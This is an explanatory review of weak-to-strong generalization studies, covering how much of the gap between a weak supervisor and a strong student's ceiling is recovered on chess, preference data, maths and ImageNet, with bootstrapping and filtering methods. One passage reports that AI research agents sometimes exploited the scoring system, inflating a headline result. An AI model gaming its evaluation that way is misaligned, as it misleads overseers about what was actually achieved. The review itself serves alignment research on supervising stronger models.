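In the OpenAI experiments, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It rose with supervisor size and could exceed 40% when the student was only a little larger than the supervisor.

### A flat score or a rising ceiling

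PGR can fall while students' scores rise if the ceiling rises faster, as in the first worked example. It can also fall because larger students stop improving.

With the smallest supervisors, larger students were no more accurate than smaller ones. With stronger supervisors, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off as the gap widened. Burns and colleagues note that it might eventually decline.

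A flat curve can also hide a drop in performance caused by finetuning. OpenAI's models could solve some puzzles without finetuning, and the larger ones solved more, so they had more to lose. In some cases, a student with a much weaker supervisor scored lower than it had before finetuning.

Recovery may fall because weak supervisors mostly solve easy puzzles. To test what models learn from easy puzzles alone, Burns and colleagues finetuned them on correct answers to puzzles below a difficulty cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300 Elo. The models did better on the full test set than before finetuning, but about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated above 2000. So even a supervisor's correct labels may teach a strong student little about hard positions, which presumably make up more of the gap between supervisor and ceiling as the ceiling rises.

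The longer training may also contribute to the decline in PGR, since it gives students more time to fit the supervisor's mistakes. But larger students agreed less with their supervisors here too, so more copying alone can't explain the decline.

The chess experiments in *Trust Functions* do not reproduce the decline. These are the results for naive finetuning on 50,000 weak labels, with PGR worked out from the reported scores:

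| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Strong ceiling | Raw gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 15.2 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | 6.9 | 27.0 | 36.3 | 20.1 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 26.8 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 39.9 | 31.2 | 0.95 |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B | 28.5 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 8.5 | 0.35 |
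| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 9.8 | 0.38 |

PGR dips at 4 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family and then recovers. It hardly changes between the two OLMo2 students. Raw gain rises throughout.

This experiment differs from OpenAI's. Uzunoğlu and colleagues described the board as a list of pieces and squares, and before finetuning every model scored 0%, often because it didn't write a valid move. So part of each student's gain is learning how to answer, which wrong labels can teach as well as right ones. Learning this takes many examples. With 500 correct labels, the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter students still scored about zero, and with 10,000 they reached 18.6% and 28.4%.

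The Qwen3 ceilings are also doubtful. They rise by only 3.6 points between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the 4-billion-parameter model did better with 25,000 correct labels (38.7%) than with 50,000 (36.3%). If the larger students' true ceilings are higher than measured, their PGR in the table is too high. The results show that larger students can keep improving under a very weak chess supervisor, but they are weak evidence against a decline in PGR over OpenAI's much wider range of models.

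### Bootstrapping

If small gaps give high recovery and large gaps give low recovery, it makes sense to cross a large gap in several small steps. Alignment researchers had already proposed this for superhuman models, with each generation helping to align a slightly more capable one. Burns and colleagues tested it on chess with two intermediate models:

1. The original supervisor, trained on correct answers, labels 50,000 puzzles, and a somewhat larger model trains on those labels.
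2. This first intermediate model labels 50,000 new puzzles for a second, larger one.
3. The second intermediate model labels another 50,000 new puzzles for the final student.

Only the original supervisor trains on correct answers. The final student trains on the same number of weak labels as it would in a single step, so any improvement must come from better labels.

Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas with direct training it had levelled off. In preliminary experiments, however, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward models. Burns and colleagues find this intuitive, because PGR on those tasks rose with the gap or stayed roughly constant, so small steps had no advantage over a large one.

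### When small steps should win

Whether that reasoning holds depends on what happens to the intermediate models' errors. Suppose the supervisor scores 40%, the next three models have ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%, and a small step has a PGR of 0.4. The first student gains 4 of the 10 available points and reaches 44%, which is 6 points below its ceiling. The chain's result depends on whether later students can recover those 6 points.

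| Later students | First student (ceiling 50) | Second student (ceiling 60) | Final student (ceiling 70) | PGR of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy their teacher exactly | 44 | 44 | 44 | 0.13 |
| Keep inherited errors, recover 0.4 of the new ability | 44 | 48 | 52 | 0.40 |
| Recover 0.4 of everything their teacher lacks | 44 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 0.61 |

In the middle row, every step adds 6 points to the shortfall, which grows from 6 to 12 to 18. The chain recovers the same share of the whole gap as each step recovers of its own gap. It therefore beats a single large step only if the large step's PGR is below 0.4, meaning that PGR falls as the gap grows. This is the case where the OpenAI team's explanation is exactly right.

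In the bottom row, each student also repairs some of the errors that it inherits. If d is the shortfall after one step, g the rise in the ceiling at each step and r the PGR, then

next shortfall = (1 − r) · (d + g)

Here the shortfall grows more slowly, from 6 to 9.6 to 11.8 points, and would level off at 15 however long the chain. Bootstrapping would then help even if PGR were the same for large and small gaps. A single step would need a PGR above 0.61 to do better than bootstrapping.

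The reward-model result is evidence against the bottom row, at least for that task. Recovery on it was usually about 10%, whatever the gap. If each student had repaired inherited errors at that rate, three equal steps would have recovered about 19%, but bootstrapping brought no improvement. Under the middle row, bootstrapping would have lowered recovery on the language tasks, because large steps recovered more than small ones. It brought small improvements instead, which suggests that students did repair some inherited errors. Both experiments were preliminary, so this is only a rough guide.

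Later steps in a chain may do worse than the PGR curves suggest, because those curves come from supervisors trained on correct labels, whereas a chain's intermediate models train on weak labels. An intermediate model may score higher than the original supervisor mostly because of what it learned in pretraining. The next student is larger and probably knows most of that already, so the higher score overstates how much it can learn from the intermediate model.

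### Later tests of small steps

Two studies from 2026 compared chains with single steps over several model sizes and got conflicting results. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used chess again, with a chain of Qwen3 models that went from 0.6 billion parameters to 1.7, 4, 8 and finally 14 billion. Bao, Li and colleagues, in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used maths problems and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

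In the maths study, Bao and colleagues first trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. A larger student then wrote its own solutions instead of copying the supervisor's. For each token, it received a reward equal to the supervisor's log-probability for that token minus its own. This pushed the student towards tokens that the supervisor rated as more likely than the student did. In a second version, the reward compared the supervisor after reinforcement learning with the same model before it, to pass on only what that training had changed. In the chains, the best version of each student supervised the next one.

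The scores below are percentages of correct answers. "One step" means direct supervision by the smallest model.

| Task and method | Student | One step | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, unfiltered labels | Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| Chess, unfiltered labels | Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Chess, unfiltered labels | Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| Chess, filtered labels | Qwen3-4B | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| Chess, filtered labels | Qwen3-8B | 38.0 | 40.1 |
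| Chess, filtered labels | Qwen3-14B | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| Maths, first version | Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Maths, first version | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 70.0–71.3 |
| Maths, first version | Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| Maths, second version | Qwen2.5-3B | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| Maths, second version | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| Maths, second version | Qwen2.5-14B | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Small steps still beat a single step on chess, but not by much with unfiltered labels. The 4-billion-parameter student improved the most, by 3.1 points, and also had the lowest PGR in a single step. That fits the argument for small steps, though one student is weak evidence. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the chain replaced a supervisor that scored 6.9% with one that scored 34.2%, but the student gained only one point.

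Filtering helped more than stepping through intermediate models. The filter is the same kind of small network that the team used to select labels on the multiple-choice benchmarks. For the largest student, the chain alone added 1.0 point, the filter alone added 6.0, and the two together added 10.1. A single filtered step from an 8-billion-parameter supervisor brought the student to 46.1%, less than the filtered chain achieved. A filter removes many of the intermediate models' errors before the next student is trained on them. But it must be trained on puzzles with known answers, and each new supervisor needs its own filter, so the filtered chain uses correct labels at every stage, while ordinary bootstrapping uses them only at the start.

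Bao and colleagues ran each configuration on maths only once, and the margins are small, but all eight chains did worse than the single step. Longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones.

The PGR from a single step may explain part of the disagreement. With each student's score after its own reinforcement learning as the ceiling, the first version's single step gives a PGR of about 0.64 for the 3-billion-parameter student and 0.80 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Recovery rose with the gap, so small steps had little benefit. However, most of that rise existed before any weak supervision. The untrained students already scored well above the supervisor, enough for PGRs of about 0.40 and 0.69.

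*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found a different, limited benefit from using an intermediate model on preference data. When a second objective conflicted with harmlessness, the intermediate model somewhat reduced the student's tendency to fail where its supervisor lacked the knowledge to notice.

The maths experiments also support the suspicion that an intermediate model's score overstates its value as a teacher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the chain scored 53.0% and the original supervisor 39.8%, yet the 3-billion-parameter student learned slightly less from the 1.5-billion-parameter model than from the original supervisor. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may pass on only some of what the first model gained from reinforcement learning.

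A similar mismatch appeared outside the chains. A 3-billion-parameter model stopped early in reinforcement learning scored 66.0%, and a fully trained model half its size scored 63.6%. The same 7-billion-parameter student reached 73.8% when supervised by the first and 77.5% when supervised by the second. Despite its lower score, the smaller supervisor had probably gained more from reinforcement learning, so its supervision could add more to what the student had already learned.

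## Preference data: low recovery in 2023 and what later methods changed

The language benchmarks and the chess puzzles showed opposite trends. On preference data, Burns and colleagues found almost no trend, because their students recovered little of the gap regardless of its size. This was their least encouraging result, and it came from the task closest to the one that worries alignment researchers.

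The models in these experiments are reward models, which predict which of two responses to a prompt people would prefer. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model on human comparisons and then train the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad response, the assistant can learn to write that kind of response.

To turn a language model into a reward model, Burns and colleagues replaced its final layer with a single output, so that it gives one number, r, for each response. The model scores responses A and B to the same conversation separately, and its predicted probability that people prefer B is

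P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If A scores 1 and B scores 2, the probability is 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing.

The data came from a private mixture of the datasets behind ChatGPT's reward models. The supervisors trained on half of the comparisons and labelled the other half with probabilities. The students then trained on these weak labels for one pass. Burns and colleagues scored every model by how often it favoured the response the human labeller chose. They did not train an assistant, so their results don't show how well such a reward model would work once an assistant is optimised against it.

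### Low recovery at every gap

With naive finetuning, PGR was usually around 10%. It almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute, and it stayed roughly constant as the gap grew.

If PGR stays constant as the student's ceiling rises further above the supervisor, the raw gain grows, but so does the shortfall. At a PGR of 10%, a student whose ceiling is 10 points above the supervisor gains 1 point and falls 9 points short of that ceiling. If the ceiling is 20 points above, the student gains 2 points and falls 18 short.

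Burns and colleagues list the contrast with the language benchmarks as an open question. People often disagree about which response is better, but random disagreement in the test labels can't lower PGR by itself. If labellers pick the wrong response in a random 20% of test comparisons, a model with a true accuracy of a scores 0.2 + 0.6a. A supervisor, student and ceiling with true accuracies of 70%, 71% and 80% would then score 62%, 62.6% and 68%, and PGR would be 0.10 with or without the noise. The noise does shrink the gap between supervisor and ceiling from 10 points to 6, which makes PGR harder to measure.

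A likelier explanation is that a reward model has more to learn from its labels than a model that answers science questions. Weak labels work well when the student only needs them to identify the task. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* found that strong models trained on correct labels from one preference dataset fell about 5 points short on others, so they had probably learned some conventions specific to that dataset's labellers and style. A student has to learn such conventions from its labels, and a weak supervisor's labels convey them only as well as the supervisor has learned them. This would keep recovery low at any capability gap, though nobody has tested the explanation directly on OpenAI's data.

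### Overfitting to weak labels

The OpenAI students overfitted to the weak labels even though they saw each comparison only once. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples, usually over several passes, and does worse on new ones. These students overfitted because the
 weak labels reflect how the supervisor judges responses, including its mistakes, as well as human preferences. A student that learns to judge as the supervisor does gets better at predicting the supervisor's label for a new comparison and can get worse at predicting the human's.

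The decline appeared mainly across wide gaps, where true accuracy often peaked well before the end of the pass, while near-peers typically kept improving. A student that has risen well above a much weaker supervisor can lose a lot of accuracy before it returns to the supervisor's level, whereas a near-peer's best score is already close to its supervisor's. The decline therefore doesn't require larger students to be better imitators, and they agreed with their supervisors less often, on preference data as on the other tasks.

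To estimate how much overfitting reduced PGR, Burns and colleagues used each student's highest accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, a large relative improvement on a base of 10%. The true effect of overfitting is probably a little smaller, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. The team calls this kind of early stopping "cheating" because it requires correct labels, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have.

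On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, but only 10 points higher than stopping by held-out weak labels. Stopping by weak labels therefore gained about 5 of the 15 available points. Weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop because a student's agreement with its supervisor can keep rising after its true accuracy has begun to fall. With the confidence loss, which rewards copying the supervisor less, stopping at the best moment added only about 5 points over stopping by weak labels at large gaps, compared with 15 under naive finetuning.

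Overfitting may also have flattened the trend for reward models, since it was worst for students far more capable than their supervisors. But stopping training at the ideal point would have added 5 points on average, too little to bring recovery close to that on the language benchmarks.

### Training on the text first

Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement by training the student on the text of the comparison data before it saw any weak labels. The student learned to predict each conversation followed by each of its candidate responses. The text included the responses that labellers had ranked worst, and nothing in it showed which responses people preferred. They aimed to make the relevant features of responses more prominent inside the model, much as training on online reviews gives a language model a clear internal representation of sentiment.

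This step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved the models trained on correct labels, so the team gave the ceiling model the same step and measured PGR against its higher score. PGR also rose when both the student and its supervisor had the extra step, so the gain did not come only from giving the student training that its supervisor lacked.

Training on the text, combined with ideal early stopping, brought PGR to about 30 to 40%, which Burns and colleagues consider competitive with their results on language and chess. No overseer could fully reproduce that figure, because choosing the stopping point requires correct labels. The text may also have helped more than it should, because some of the responses came from people or stronger models. A student trained on many good responses may learn what good responses look like, even without labels. Burns and colleagues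 suggest collecting responses only from weaker models to rule this out.

If much of the ceiling depends on the conventions of one dataset, it makes sense that exposure to that dataset helps. The result also shows that the capability gap did not limit recovery to 10%, since the same models recovered two or three times as much after a different preparation.

### The same models on other datasets

OpenAI's preference data is private, but *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested reward models on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The Llama supervisor had 1 billion parameters and its student 8 billion. The Qwen3 supervisor had 1.7 billion and its student 8 billion. These are the results for naive finetuning, averaged over three training runs, with the distance from supervisor to ceiling worked out from the reported gain and PGR where necessary:

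| Dataset | Llama: ceiling minus supervisor | Llama: raw gain | Llama: PGR | Qwen3: ceiling minus supervisor | Qwen3: raw gain | Qwen3: PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.32 | 3.5 | −3.1 | −0.88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.73 |
| UltraFeedback | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.73 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.89 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.23 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.61 |
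| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.46 | 0.1 | 0.8 | about 10 |
| RAIL | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 2.7 | −0.5 | −0.19 |

Most of the Qwen3 PGR values mean very little. On four of the six datasets, the supervisor was within a point of the ceiling, so tiny changes in accuracy produced PGRs from −0.89 to about 10. The raw gains are more useful, and they show that three of the six students beat their supervisors.

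The Llama results are more informative, although their distances to the ceiling are also small. PGR ranged from 0.32 to 1.46 across six cases that used the same two models and the same method, so the gap in parameters can't account for any of this variation. The distance to the ceiling doesn't account for it either, because HelpSteer3 has the largest distance and the lowest PGR, but RAIL has the smallest distance and the second-lowest PGR.

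All six Llama values are well above OpenAI's 10%. One reason may be that the Llama models were instruction-tuned and had already learned a good deal about how an assistant should respond, whereas OpenAI started from models that had only been pretrained. If so, the Llama student needed less help from its supervisor's labels. The same difficulty affects the newer language results, where much of a student's lead existed before weak supervision began.

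The study also compared several training methods for the Llama pair on HelpSteer3, where naive finetuning left the most to recover. PGR here is the raw gain divided by the distance of 5.3 points to the ceiling:

| Method | Raw gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Student writes reasons, supervisor picks the label | −15.7 | −2.95 |
| Confidence loss | −2.1 | −0.40 |
| Naive finetuning | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| Early stopping on validation data | 2.5 | 0.47 |
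| Penalty for changing the weights | 2.7 | 0.51 |
| Penalty for changing the activations | 3.6 | 0.67 |

The best of these methods keeps a frozen copy of the untrained student. During training, it penalises the student when its internal activations on the response tokens move away from those of the copy. This is meant to let the student learn the task from weak labels without losing what it already knew. A strong penalty hurt because the student could hardly adapt. The researchers chose the weight of the penalty using this dataset.

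HelpSteer3 has only 915 test comparisons, so the standard error of a single accuracy is about 1.4 points, or 0.27 in PGR. The order of the last three methods is therefore uncertain, but the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be noise.

Those supervisors labelled the same kind of data they had trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead trained Qwen2.5 supervisors with 0.5 billion parameters on comparisons about helpfulness, then had them label comparisons about harmlessness for a student with 7 billion. They trained several supervisors from different random seeds, because supervisors that do equally well on familiar data can differ a lot on unfamiliar data. The student began with examples on which all the supervisors agreed, then learned how much weight to give each supervisor as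 it trained. This improved alignment by 33% over the best alternative method without changing the size of any model.

### Closer pairs in the contrastive study

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (October 2025) examines the capability gap directly. Its supervisors write the responses the student learns from, rather than choosing between two existing ones.

Each supervisor comes in two versions, one from before it was trained on preferences and one from after. The difference between the two indicates what that training taught the supervisor. When the supervisor writes a response, it chooses at each step the token with the highest value of

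(1 − α) · log(p_after / p_before) + α · log(p_after)

where p_before and p_after are the token's probabilities in the two versions and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Tokens with less than a tenth of the probability of the likeliest one are excluded. Suppose preference training left one token's probability at 40% and raised another's from 10% to 30%. With α = 0.5, the first token scores −0.46 and the second −0.05, so the supervisor writes the second, although the first is likelier.

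The student first learns to imitate these responses. It then trains on pairs of responses, one from the supervisor, marked as preferred, and one from the student itself, marked as rejected. GPT-4 then compares the student's responses with those of a reference model on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the student wins.

The study found that closer pairs and larger students improve more, but both findings are hard to interpret. For closer pairs, it compares a 7-billion-parameter student under a supervisor of the same size with one under a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor. In the same-size pair, the model is supervising itself, so the capability gap is zero. The result therefore shows that self-training worked better than weak supervision, but not that a narrow gap works better than a wide one. The larger supervisor probably also writes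 better responses, which is the usual confound when only the supervisor changes.

For larger students, the study compares 3 billion parameters supervising 7 billion with 1.5 billion supervising 3 billion. The supervisor doubles in size along with the student, and either change could explain the larger improvement. A fairer test keeps the supervisor fixed. The study's main results allow this for two supervisors with 3 billion parameters, using win rates averaged over the benchmarks:

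| Supervisor | Student | Student before | Student after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 22.8 | 45.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 52.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3-8B | 26.5 | 42.8 | 16.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.2-3B | 21.8 | 34.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Llama3-8B | 26.5 | 41.6 | 15.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 51.7 | 16.5 |

Both larger students improved less than the small one under the Qwen supervisor but more under the Llama supervisor, so the claim that larger students gain more does not hold in general for a fixed supervisor. Switching supervisors changed the larger students' final scores by about a point, well within the margin of error.

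Gains in win rate are also hard to compare across students that start at different levels. A 10-point rise from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds of winning by 2.25, while a 10-point rise from 45% to 55% multiplies them by only 1.5.

The supervision was also not entirely weak. To train the supervisors on preferences, the researchers ranked their responses with a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is larger than any Qwen model in the study. The students may have learned partly from this reward model through their supervisors, and a 7-billion-parameter supervisor could probably absorb more from it than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

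The study does clearly show that the results depend on the method. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student imitated text from the 3-billion-parameter supervisor before preference training, its average win rate fell from 35.2% to 23.4%. Imitating the same supervisor after preference training left it almost unchanged at 35.9%, while the contrastive method raised it to 52.7%.

### One pair of models, many methods

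In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported an experiment that searched for better methods while keeping the pair of models fixed. The two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, differ substantially in performance and are quick to train. They come from different generations of the Qwen series, so the eightfold difference in parameter count probably understates the gap in capability.

The main test used chat preferences. The models trained on two versions of the HelpSteer dataset, and the researchers tested them on comparisons from the same source and from two unfamiliar benchmarks. To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

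- training on all the weak labels
- training only on those that the supervisor was confident about
- drawing out the student's own judgments without labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent got a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, but no prescribed way of working. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. Over five days, they worked a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, which means that a student trained only on weak supervision almost matched one trained on correct labels.

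In one of the agents' simple methods, the student trains on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. The student thus learns the reliable patterns first and makes only small adjustments on the noisier labels. The method reached a PGR of 0.68, almost three times the baseline, using only the original weak labels and the supervisor's confidence in them.

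A method with a PGR of 0.78 corrects the weak labels before training on them. It gets the untrained student's prediction of which response is better, using several prompts and both orders of the responses, and estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of comparison. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's prediction with the supervisor's label. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor labels B as better and is wrong on 30% of similar comparisons. The weight for A is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the weight for B is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the corrected label gives A a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method uses the student's improved predictions to correct them again.

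Another method reached 0.93 by relying even more on the student. It searches the student's activations, without using labels, for a direction that consistently distinguishes better responses from worse ones. It then gives more weight to weak labels that agree with this direction. After a first round of training, it adjusts the student so that its answers are confident and stay the same when the two responses swap places. The final prediction combines 16 students trained this way.

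These last two methods use the supervisor as one source of evidence among several, which probably explains much of their success. If most of the information comes from the student, a weaker supervisor should do less damage, and PGR should depend less on the capability gap. But the student then has to be good enough at the task for its own judgments to be useful.

The results on maths and code support this. Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods from the chat experiment to judging mathematical answers and code. They allowed themselves to tune settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the most effective method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. It relied heavily on the judgments the student made before training,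 which were much weaker on code than on maths.

The new datasets are also a fairer test than the original one, because the agents sometimes exploited the scoring system. The 0.97 on chat preferences may therefore be inflated, even though Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The PGR of 0.94 on maths is better evidence that the method is useful, because the agents had not been working on maths when they found it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner have since had similar agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, and these methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

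PGR depends on the method as well as on the pair of models. In the OpenAI experiments, changing the gap by orders of magnitude left recovery on preference data at around 10%. Wen and colleagues raised recovery from 0.23 to 0.97 without changing the gap. A curve of PGR against the gap therefore applies to one method, and another method could give a curve with a different height or slope. Readers can learn almost nothing about the effect of the gap by comparing a narrow-gap result from one paper with a wide-gap result from another, unless both papers used the same method on the same data.

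The improvement did not carry over to a production model. Wen and colleagues applied the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat responses. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between responses were too slight to correct the weak labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, because they asked the model to answer A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

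The model, the data and the training system all changed together, so this failure is not evidence that wider gaps make the method worse. But Wen and colleagues expect the success of a method to depend on scale. Ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with their small models but might work with more capable ones, while a method that relies on a strong student's judgments before training might fail with a small student. The best method for a narrow gap may therefore not be the best for a wide one, and a fair comparison of gaps would require tuning the method separately for each supervisor-student pair.

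## Image classification: one student under weaker and stronger supervisors

The OpenAI experiments mostly widened the capability gap by making the student larger. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) instead varied the gap by using one student with a series of supervisors that differed in accuracy.

The task was to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The student was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Both networks stayed frozen, and training changed only the linear classifier, or head, on top of each. To get supervisors of different strengths, Liu and Alahi retrained AlexNet's head for different numbers of steps. The student's ceiling was about 74%.

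PGR was substantial when the supervisor's accuracy was closest to the ceiling, and it fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker.

With the ceiling fixed at 74%, a weaker supervisor would produce a weaker student even if PGR stayed the same. At a PGR of 0.6, for example, a supervisor at 60% would produce a student at 68.4%, and a supervisor at 40% would produce a student at 60.4%. Liu and Alahi's result is worse because PGR also drops. If it fell to 0.3 for the 40% supervisor, the student would reach only 50.2%. In this example, the student's gain over its supervisor would still rise, from 8.4 to 10.2 points.

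The trend is probably not an artefact of supervisors being nearly as accurate as the student. Fully trained AlexNet supervisors score about 55 to 57% in similar experiments, so even the strongest supervisor here was presumably about 17 points below the student's ceiling. With a gap that large, sampling error from 10,000 test images changes PGR by less than 0.03.

All the supervisors used the same AlexNet features, so architecture doesn't confound the comparison. But a supervisor with a half-trained head may make different mistakes from a smaller, fully trained network, which is closer to what most other studies use.

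### AlexNet and DINO in other experiments

The OpenAI team ran the original version of this experiment with one AlexNet supervisor and two DINO students, a ResNet-50 (an older convolutional design) and a vision transformer.

| Student | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Strong ceiling | Raw gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| DINO vision transformer | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 0.42 |

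The stronger student gained more points but recovered less of the gap, as in chess. Two students with different architectures are weak evidence of a trend, and the team also trained the ResNet head for 20 passes through the data and the transformer head for five. Unlike the language models, the student can't have memorised the answers in pretraining, because DINO doesn't use category labels.

Later results with the same pair show how much the gain depends on how that one linear layer is trained. Jeon and colleagues used an AlexNet supervisor at 54.9% and the same kind of transformer, and their student reached 66.8% against a ceiling of 74.5%. Their PGR was therefore 0.61, well above OpenAI's 0.42, with a slightly weaker supervisor. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) also reports a higher student accuracy than OpenAI's, and its setup differed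 only in using a student head that blends 100 linear classifiers. So the training recipe changed PGR about as much as OpenAI's change of student did. Liu and Alahi's series avoids this problem because it makes the comparison within one study.

If PGR falls as the gap widens, bootstrapping through intermediate models ought to help. When Jeon and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, the student reached 65.7%, slightly worse than with naive finetuning. Perhaps the intermediate models passed on too many of their errors.

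### Several narrow supervisors

To address a wide gap, Liu and Alahi divided the work among specialists, splitting the 1,000 categories evenly among two, four or eight AlexNet supervisors. The student, this time a newer DINOv2 transformer, first trained on labels from a single generalist. They then labeled each image with the answer of the specialist closest to the student's current prediction, and dropped labels that disagreed too much with the student.

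When the right specialist was chosen for every image, the supervisors' accuracy rose by more than 5 points each time their number doubled. Part of this gain is automatic, because choosing the right one of eight specialists already rules out 875 categories. When the student chose the specialists, accuracy improved by about two-thirds as much. Together with the filtering, eight specialists raised PGR on ImageNet by more than 15% over a single supervisor. On DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches, paintings and other styles, six specialists raised it by 14 to 17%.

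This narrows the gap without making any one supervisor's network more capable. Like the best methods on preference data, it relies on the student being good enough to judge its supervisors.

### Labels close to chance

A supervisor can also be so weak that its labels contain almost no information. The cost is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no task with random errors. Write the two answers as +1 and −1, and suppose each label is right with probability a. The average label for an example whose true answer is y is then

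a · y − (1 − a) · y = (2a − 1) · y

The factor 2a − 1 is the strength of the signal, which ranges from 0 for coin flips to 1 for perfect labels. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the signal quadruples the number of examples needed. In general, that number grows as 1/(2a − 1)².

For example, a feature might match the true answer on 60% of examples. The student has to detect that it matches the labels more than half the time. The last column gives the number of examples at which the feature's match rate with the labels is two standard errors above 50%.

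| Label accuracy | Signal, 2a − 1 | Feature matches the label | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% | 100 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 55% | 400 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 51% | 10,000 |

If the supervisor's accuracy drops from 75% to 55%, the student needs 25 times as much data. The drop from 75% to 65% multiplies the data needed by 2.8, and the drop from 65% to 55% multiplies it by another 9. At 50% no amount of data helps, and below 50% the student learns the wrong answer.

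With a fixed dataset, this alone could make PGR collapse under the weakest supervisors. On yes-or-no tasks, a small model may well be in this range. With k possible answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the signal is (k · a − 1)/(k − 1). For ImageNet's 1,000 categories and a supervisor with 55% accuracy, the signal is still 0.55. AlexNet is far above chance, so this effect can't explain the fall in PGR on images unless some of the half-trained heads were extremely poor.

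In Jeon and colleagues' study, a Qwen supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters scored much closer to chance, answering 25.7% of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam correctly. A student with 7 billion parameters reached 26.0%, and one with 70 billion reached 27.6%. The larger student reached 36.4% when trained on correct labels, so its gain over the supervisor was only about 18% of what correct labels produced.

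### Errors that more data teach

The calculation assumes that the supervisor's errors are random and average out, but a real supervisor's errors depend on the example. If it mislabels every photograph taken at night, a dataset ten times larger contains ten times as many mislabeled night photographs, so more data does not average the error out.

Average accuracy doesn't show which case applies. Suppose two-thirds of the examples in a yes-or-no task are easy and the rest are hard. The supervisor is right 75% of the time in every row below. The last column gives the score of a student that has unlimited data, learns the most common label for each kind of example, and applies nothing it learns about one kind to the other.

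| Supervisor on easy examples | Supervisor on hard examples | Supervisor overall | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 85% | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 45% | 75% | 67% |
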